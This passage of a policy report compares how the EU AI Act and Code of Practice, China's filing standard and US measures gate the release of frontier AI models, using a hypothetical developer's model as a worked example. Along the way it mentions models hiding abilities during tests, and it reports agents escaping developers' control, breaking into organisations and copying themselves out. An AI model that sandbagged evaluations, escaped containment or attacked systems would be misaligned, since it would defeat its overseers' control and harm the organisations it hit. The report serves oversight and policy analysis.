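Heron's training compute is above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, so Article 51 presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. Aldine knows the size of its training run in advance, so it should notify early, perhaps before training starts. In this example, it files on 1 February. It can argue in the same filing that Heron, despite its size, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Officials make few other decisions about Heron before its release.

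The Code then gives Aldine four weeks, until 1 March, to approve a safety framework, which must also be ready at least two weeks before release. Aldine must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days. The framework resembles the one SB 53 requires, but the Code specifies more of the contents. Aldine has to define levels of risk, list the safeguards each level requires, name who is responsible, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached.

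It must also choose "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training computation, at which to run lighter tests. These are the only tests the Code requires while Heron is still in training. They can be fully automated, and the Code's quality standards for evaluations do not apply to them.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

Before release, Aldine has to complete a full assessment. It starts by identifying the risks, and the Code does not let it leave out any of these four:

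- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Aldine also compiles a longer list of possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and decides for itself which of them are systemic. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk, such as a criminal gang using Heron to find a flaw in hospital software and lock patient records.

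Next, Aldine analyses each risk. It gathers outside information (such as records of past incidents), tests Heron, works out how the harm could unfold, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The Code is most demanding about the tests. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results, and the results must reflect how the model behaves outside the laboratory. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenario would. They must use methods that reduce the chance of the model hiding its abilities, which is a greater danger when the model can tell it is being tested. They also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

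SB 53 has nothing comparable. The Code is meant to raise *s* in the earlier formula, the chance that an assessment finds the danger, as well as *c*, the chance that a company does the assessment at all. But the state-of-the-art methods it calls for do not remove the evaluation gap.

### The developer draws its own line

Aldine must now decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it wrote itself. The Code restricts the form of these criteria but lets Aldine choose where to set the threshold for acceptable risk. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must define risk levels that are measurable and relate to the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. Aldine must also add a safety margin for uncertainty and explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.

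Suppose Aldine's framework allows a release without extra cyber safeguards only if the model breaks into a simulated company network in fewer than 50% of attempts. Heron succeeds in 42%. Aldine adds a margin of 10 points because its testers may have missed some of Heron's ability, and the total of 52% is over the limit. A rival with a limit of 70% could get the same score, add the same margin and release its model without extra safeguards. Both companies could be following the Code if each had justified its limit.

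Unlike SB 53, the Code allows a signatory to proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or cancel the release as necessary, and repeat the assessment. This is a real constraint, but the company both defines acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets that definition. Stelling and colleagues found that developers defined tolerable risk poorly.

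### Safeguards and outside evaluators

Because Heron failed Aldine's own test, Aldine has to add safeguards. The Code suggests several, including filtering the training data, blocking dangerous requests, and initially giving access only to vetted users. Aldine can choose its safeguards, but they must hold up against attempts to defeat them.

A separate commitment requires Aldine to protect Heron from theft by insiders and by outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. Aldine must plan for stronger attackers, such as foreign governments, only if it expects them. The Code counts the model itself as a possible insider threat and calls for sandboxes, isolated environments that a model should not be able to leave.

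Aldine must also have independent outsiders evaluate Heron. It chooses them, explains its choice to the AI Office, and gives them the same kind of access and time that its own testers get. The outsiders must not depend on Aldine financially or be under its control.

One of the two exceptions lets a company do without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It must then count their absence as an additional source of uncertainty. This exception could matter a lot while there are few qualified evaluators.

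The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. Heron would not qualify if it was clearly more capable than its predecessors, but a smaller model might. The older model need not have gone through the Code's assessment if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, the company understands it well, and the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

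After release, Aldine must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to Heron, including a version with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish criticism, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### The report to the AI Office

Aldine has to give the AI Office a Model Report on Heron by release day. The report contains Aldine's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, the test results, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check whether the scores mean what Aldine claims.

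If the AI Office considers Aldine to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, on 22 September. Aldine would still have to explain without delay why it is proceeding. Either way, it does not have to wait for a reply before releasing Heron. With the extension, the AI Office might read the full safety argument three weeks after the public starts using the model.

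Aldine must update the report if its reasons for judging the risks acceptable no longer hold. It must also finish a new assessment before releasing a significantly changed version of Heron. While Heron remains among its most capable models, Aldine should generally send the AI Office an update at least every six months.

The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. California relies on outsiders to compare a company's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. In Europe, officials are responsible for much of that work, and they see more of the evidence than the public does.

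### Reporting incidents

If Aldine discovers in December that criminals probably used Heron to break into a hospital's network, its deadline for reporting the incident starts running. A reasonable suspicion that the model was directly or indirectly involved is enough.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
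| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Aldine would have five days to file an initial report, or two if the attack had seriously and irreversibly damaged the hospital's operations. It would then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

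These rules cover much more than California's. Aldine would have to report the theft of Heron's weights within five days even if nobody was hurt. It does not have to report each *near miss*, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss may still require it to reassess its framework and update the Model Report.

### What signing the Code changes

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must still meet Article 55 and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

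The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. All three have released *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, and the Code's requirements for monitoring and control are harder to meet for such models. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

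### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it request documents and information, Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and Article 93 lets it request safeguards or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Article 101 lets it fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than SB 53 allows.

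The procedure for using these powers is new. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation that governs it entered into force on 10 August. It sets out how providers must open their models to inspection and how they can defend themselves before they are fined.

The first requests for information went out later that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, during the weekend when the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, publicised them. One set of requests, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries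 of their training data.

It is less clear how binding these requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes such requests as generally legally binding, but adds that a company need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a finished product rather than the underlying model. For models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, so a developer that ignored one because of its title would risk a fine.

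By then the Commission had a concrete case to pursue. During the summer, agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into three other organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the providers should "get their house in order" and mentioned restricting, withdrawing or recalling models as a last resort. The European Commission says its Scientific Panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

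*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays its account that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (KultureGeek, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. The Commission received their answers on 24 November.

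Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, is the latest report. It cites unnamed sources who said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced any fines. On that schedule, proceedings would begin five or six months after the attack on Hugging Face, and leading developers can release several models in that time.

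Limited staff may be one reason for the pace. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the AI Office's staff at around 125, who also handle copyright and other subjects. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe before the new powers took effect, gave a figure of 140, of whom 40 worked on safety. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, says staffing is nowhere near enough for the risks.

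### Models used only inside a company

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may also settle how far the Act applies before release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The agents' unplanned escape onto the internet therefore does not seem to count as such testing.

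The Commission has arguments on its side too. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as its release and use. Recital 97, an introductory passage of the Act, exempts models that companies use for purely internal purposes, but not those with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

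Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during testing. The Commission's spokesman told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* similarly said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the market. On this view, the law could punish a developer for an escape but would do little to make the developer test containment beforehand. Bloomberg's sources suggest a stronger theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. No court has yet ruled on either theory.

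Suppose Aldine trains Heron 2 and lets its engineers use it for ten months before release. As a signatory, Aldine has promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and not to use a model whose risks it has found unacceptable. But the full assessment, with outside evaluators and a Model Report, is due only before release. For most of those ten months, Aldine might run only the lighter tests.

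### Slipping past the compute threshold

A developer can stay below 10^25 operations and still produce a dangerous model. One way, described earlier, is to run the model for longer when it answers. Another is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Under Recital 111 of the Act, computation used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the threshold, but this closes much less of the gap than it seems to.

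Suppose Heron uses 4 × 10^11 operations to produce one *token*, a short piece of text. Generating a trillion tokens as training material would take 4 × 10^23 operations. If Aldine then trained a smaller model on this material with 3 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 3.4 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. The recital does not mention the 4 × 10^25 operations that made Heron able to produce useful training material.

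A company could also start from someone else's open-weight model and improve it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model of Heron's size, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 10^25 operations, the threshold for a new frontier model, to make such a model much more capable without taking on a provider's duties.

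The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert, which needs a simple majority of the panel's members. But someone has to notice the model first. Its developer has no duty to report it, and the signs of danger may become clear only after release.

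Older models are exempt only temporarily. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Open-weight models after release

The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Aldine would therefore have to complete the whole sequence before publishing Heron's weights. Anyone could then download the weights and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. That might take 10^20 operations, less than 1/100,000 of what the one-third rule requires, so the person who did it would not become a provider and would have no duty under the Act to assess the result.

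The responsibility therefore stays with Aldine, which has to consider before release how easily others could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The Code requires safeguards that withstand such retraining and suit the way the company distributes the model. If no safeguard can, an honest assessment would have to treat Heron as if it had none, and the only safe option might be to keep the weights private. If Aldine released the weights and its assessment proved wrong, the Commission could order a recall and Aldine could take down its download page, but neither could delete the copies on other people's computers.

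Publishing a powerful model's weights can also lift the Code's security commitment from every weaker model on the market, because the Code exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense as far as theft is concerned, since there is little point in stealing an inferior model.

### Developers outside the EU

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps documents for the authorities and deals with them on the provider's behalf.

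Making developers comply is harder. The Commission can threaten to exclude a developer from a large market, but this matters much less to a company that gives its weights away than to one with many European customers. Other governments can also hinder enforcement. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so a large fine could cause a trade dispute.

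A developer can also avoid the Act's duty to assess a model by keeping that model out of Europe, although an agent that escaped from the developer's servers could attack a European company as easily as an American one. The developer could still face similar rules elsewhere. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

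## China: a security assessment and filing before public launch

In China, a company needs a completed filing, not just a notification to officials, before it can open a chatbot to the public. The filing rests partly on tests with fixed pass marks. The legal basis is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. That phrase is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

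The filing duty is older than these services. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by three lawyers, traces it to March 2022 rules on algorithms that recommend posts and videos. January 2023 rules extended it to services that synthesise text, voices and images.

The Measures do not specify the content of the assessment. The details are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on 1 November 2025. It was based on the National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. The standard is only recommended, as the "T" in GB/T indicates, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft it, alongside universities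 and state bodies.

### Which services have to file

China's filing rule depends on whether the public in mainland China can use a service, and it has no training compute threshold. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A developer could therefore train a very powerful model and let its own engineers use it for a year without filing, while a small company would need official clearance to offer the public a modest storytelling app.

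The Measures also do not mention open-weight models. They define a provider by the services it offers, including through programming interfaces, so a developer that only published weights could argue that it had not launched a service.

### From training data to filing

The checks begin before training. A company must take a random sample from each data source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. Under the standard, such content is mainly material that carries any of 29 listed risks, from inciting subversion of the state to invading someone's privacy. The company must sample again after collection and apply the same limit.

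The company then filters all the data it has kept. Reviewers then check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software scans at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean. The company also needs a legal basis, usually consent, for using personal information, and must combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data.

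Next, the company builds three banks of test questions:

- at least 2,000 questions to test the content of the model's answers
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse
- at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse

The first bank covers 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve concern harm to individuals and commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement. The last two apply to sensitive uses such as medicine and finance, where answers must not be grossly inaccurate or useless. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20.

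The questions the model should refuse cover the same 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics.

For the main test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from the first bank and has people judge the answers. It draws at least 1,000 for a check by keywords or classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. In both checks, at least 90% of the model's answers, before any filtering, must be free of all 31 risks. The company also draws at least 300 questions from each refusal bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the others.

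The 90% mark is in the main body of the standard. The refusal marks and question bank sizes are in an appendix labelled "for reference", whereas TC260-003 had them in its main text.

TC260-003 also lets a company either assess itself or hire an outside agency, and the company submits the report when it files. A self-assessment report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The report may conclude that the company only partially meets the requirements, if it explains each shortfall. The 2025 standard has no equivalent chapter on reports and signatures.

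The company applies through its local internet regulator, normally the provincial office, and the national regulator completes the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An app that only calls an already filed model only has to be registered with the local office. Under Article 19 of the Measures, officials can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms and to provide technical help. The Measures set no deadline for the review and list no grounds for refusal, so reaching every pass mark does not guarantee a filing.

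After launch, an app must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. The standard requires the company to organise another assessment itself after any important update to the model. Officials can order a company that breaks the Measures to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

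### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to launch Egret, an imaginary Chinese-language chatbot. It has built the question banks and drawn the smallest samples the standard allows.

| Test | Questions | Egret's result | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged by people | 1,000 | 932 acceptable (93.2%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Answers judged by software | 1,000 | 909 acceptable (90.9%) | At least 90% | Pass |
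| Questions it should refuse | 300 | 288 refused (96%) | At least 95% | Pass |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | 21 refused (7%) | At most 5% | Fail |

Egret stayed under the limit of 100 unacceptable answers in each of the first two tests, but it refused 21 harmless questions when the limit was 15. The standard counts the model's output as compliant only if it achieves all the expected results, so Egret fails.

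The company retrains Egret to refuse less often. It now refuses only 12 of the harmless questions, or 4%. But it also refuses only 282 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 94%, which is three too few, so it fails again. The company has to teach the model to tell the two groups of questions apart, because making it more or less cautious overall improves one score and worsens the other. Without the test on harmless questions, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

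### What the pass mark measures

The 90% mark is an average over all 31 risks, with no minimum for any single risk. Suppose a company builds the smallest banks allowed, and its model gives an unacceptable answer to every question about terrorism and extremism but handles everything else perfectly. Those questions make up 50 of the 2,000 in the first bank, so about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000, and the model would score about 97.5%. In the refusal test, about 12 of the 300 questions would be on terrorism and extremism. The model would refuse the other 288, or 96%, and would usually pass that test too. Officials might catch the problem by asking their own questions, but it would not be apparent from the company's scores.

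The company also writes the test questions. The standard suggests that developers collect questions that make the model produce risky answers and use them to improve it, but does not require them to keep these questions out of the final test. A company that reused them in the test would learn little about how the model responds to new questions.

A 10% tolerance makes some sense for offensive or politically prohibited answers, because each one does limited damage, the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and the company must also screen what users type. It makes much less sense when a single answer could do great damage. A model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon in one attempt out of ten would be extremely dangerous.

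The pass marks also measure how a model answers fairly direct questions, not what it can do. The European Code's tests, by contrast, are designed to bring out dangerous abilities. Under the Chinese method, a model that could explain how to make a pathogen but refused would pass. The standard requires companies to monitor the model's inputs for attacks, but it sets no pass mark for resisting attempts to get around a refusal.

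These choices fit the aims of the regime. Zou's *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* describes the Measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and regulators also use it for political content. CSET, an American research centre, has translated a draft companion standard on training data as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. According to CSET's introduction, the draft's idea of safety includes both people's physical safety and censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule.

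### The dangers that the tests leave out

The pass marks do not measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, help an expert design a weapon, copy itself to other computers, or deceive the people overseeing it. Some questions in the banks may touch on these subjects, since the 31 risks include promoting terrorism and any other content prohibited by law. But the standard does not require any questions about chemical or biological weapons or malicious software. Its requirement most relevant to loss of control is regular inspection of models for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger.

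TC260-003 went slightly further, telling providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or replicate or modify itself, and to focus on the risk of AI being used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the warning.

Newer rules have mostly extended oversight to new kinds of service. The 2025 standard added requirements for models that run on a user's own device. These models must receive security updates, and must check generated content even when the company's servers are not involved. In September 2026, three phone assistants, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, completed filings of this kind (etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026)). The World Internet Conference lists rules on labelling AI-generated content, issued in 2025, and on human-like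 interaction and the use of agents, both from 2026. The rules on agents come closest to the risks mentioned in TC260-003, because agents can act on other computer systems, but the filing standard still has no pass mark for what an agent does with its access to those systems.

The World Internet Conference report, written largely by researchers in Beijing with contributions from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, recommends stronger measures. Developers would evaluate models for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They would also set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut systems down. The report is not binding and does not represent any government's position.

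### How many services have filed, and how many have not

The Cyberspace Administration of China announced in November that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). The pace increased during 2026, from 48 filings in January and February (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026)) to 133 in September and October.

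As ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out, the regulator counts services, and many apps can run on a single filed model, so these figures do not show the number of models or developers.

The regulator's announcements cover only successful filings. They omit waiting times and the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals, so nobody outside the authorities can calculate a refusal rate. Even a record of refusals might leave out companies that were informally advised to change their models and apply again.

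Individual cases are hard to interpret too. Apple introduced its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024. In November 2026, a related headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported that the features' Chinese filing now also covered iPads and laptops. The review may account for only part of the two-year gap, because Apple also needed a model it could offer in China, and the two countries were in a trade dispute.

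It is also unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. Its American translators, introducing the State Administration for Market Regulation text, question how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Does the Chinese gate show that compulsory gates are affordable?

China's AI industry has grown quickly under more than three years of compulsory pre-launch checks, which opponents often warn would stop an industry or drive it abroad. The number of people in China using generative AI rose by 141.7% in 2025, to 602 million (Zhang, *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025*, 2026), and passed 700 million by the end of June 2026. Chinese models are also popular with developers. In the last full week of November, Chinese models on the usage ranking of OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to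 many companies' models, processed 11.9 times as much text as American ones (etnet, *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*, 2026).

The OpenRouter figure is weak evidence about the effect of the filing requirement, because it covers one marketplace and many of its users are probably outside China, where the requirement does not apply. The growth in domestic users is more relevant, since the public services they use are the ones that must file. Even so, the industry might have grown faster without the requirement, and some start-ups may have given up or never tried to launch. The figures do rule out the claim that an industry cannot develop if companies need official clearance before launch. They also show that regulators can handle more than 60 filings a month, at least with this kind of review.

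The main objection is that China's assessment takes little time and effort because of what it tests. A company can write a few thousand questions and have its own staff mark the answers. A serious evaluation of whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control needs scarce experts, weeks of access and methods that are still unreliable. Requiring such evaluations before release, as some American proposals would, could cause much longer delays, and China's experience with content tests doesn't show how long they would be.

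The gate also does little about catastrophic risk. In the earlier formula, China may do well on carrying out the assessment (*c*) and acting on the result (*a*), because a company needs a completed filing to launch publicly. But the chance of finding the danger (*s*) is probably close to zero for dangers that the questions barely cover. If *c* and *a* are both 0.95 and *s* is 0.05, a 10% risk of a dangerous release would fall only to 9.5%. With the same *c* and *a*, tests that caught half of the dangerous models would lower the risk to 5.5%.

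That second figure is the best reason to take the Chinese example seriously. The regulator already has offices that receive applications, a registry, and the power to keep a service off the market. It could add capability evaluations to the procedure if reliable ones were available. It would also have to apply the procedure earlier to cover internal use.

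## The United States government: testing before release, voluntary and proposed

No US federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model or ask permission before releasing it. Federal agencies test some unreleased models with the developers' consent. The Commerce Department has also used an export law to take two models off the market. Members of Congress have proposed making parts of this arrangement mandatory.

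### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. In 2023 the Biden White House had persuaded leading developers to commit to testing their systems before release, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, and the agreements built on that commitment.

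Under such an agreement, the company gives government testers a model, they tell the company what they find, and the company decides what to do next. The testers may notice a danger that the company's own staff missed, which raises *s* in the earlier formula, the chance that testing finds a danger. The agreements do little to raise *a*, the chance that someone acts on the finding, because CAISI cannot stop a release.

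### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" added a second kind of testing, aimed at hacking ability. Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order gave agencies until 1 August to create a classified benchmark to measure a model's skill at cyber operations and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, decides which models reach that level. Agencies also had to create a voluntary framework for developers of covered models by the same date.

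A developer can ask the government during development whether its model is likely to be covered. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets. The model would then go to "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together, and only later to everyone else. The partners could use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check reported software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order is also meant to help small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities benefit from these tools.

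The length of the government's access was in dispute. The draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also included the secretary of commerce in the consultations.

The order has narrow aims. Its benchmark measures cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The 30 days come before release to partners, and the developer's own staff may have used the model for months by then. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

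A company that declines to take part faces no penalty, but Levi and colleagues expect that it could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, and being chosen as a trusted partner. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the framework as voluntary in form with mandatory implications.

By late November, Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* listed a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations among the administration's voluntary safeguards. The benchmark is secret, so the public cannot see where the NSA set the threshold.

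### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order promised not to create a licence, but officials could still act under other laws. On 9 June, Anthropic published the safety report for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That month the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down both models, according to a sponsor of a later bill in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. This account fits the EU official's complaint, described earlier, that American export control orders held up European testing of Mythos.

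Export law can control the release of AI models because AI services cross borders. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled software or technology abroad, and in many cases before it shares them with a foreign national inside the United States. A model on the open internet has users in many countries, and AI companies employ people from many of them. A developer that cannot reliably tell foreigners from Americans may have to switch the model off for everyone.

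The legal question under an export law is whether sending something abroad would harm national security or foreign policy. How carefully the developer tested the model may never come up, so a company can meet every requirement of California law and its own framework and still have to stop. It also has few ways to challenge the decision, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department from most of the usual rules on public notice and court review.

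The suspension was temporary. Anthropic released an updated model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, as the news site 9to5Mac reported. It is hard to judge whether the shutdown prevented any harm, because an attack that never happened leaves no evidence. The shutdown showed developers that the government can halt a model within weeks of promising not to require licences, and they now negotiate "voluntary" testing knowing this.

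### The September accord

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The Associated Press reports that the accord left regulation possible, although Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external safety auditors. The deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot, but the accord is not legally binding, so a developer that misses the date would break no law. The government can instead put pressure on developers through its contracts, its export powers and the president's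 public criticism.

Hashim and colleagues go further, writing that a bill requiring approval before every release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. That is the journalists' judgement of how the government behaves in practice, and the text of the June order says the opposite. Both can be true if companies think it unwise to release a model over officials' objections.

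### Bills with an emergency brake

Some of the federal proposals leave the release decision to the developer but let the government step in when it sees a serious danger. The most detailed of these is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains how the bill would work.

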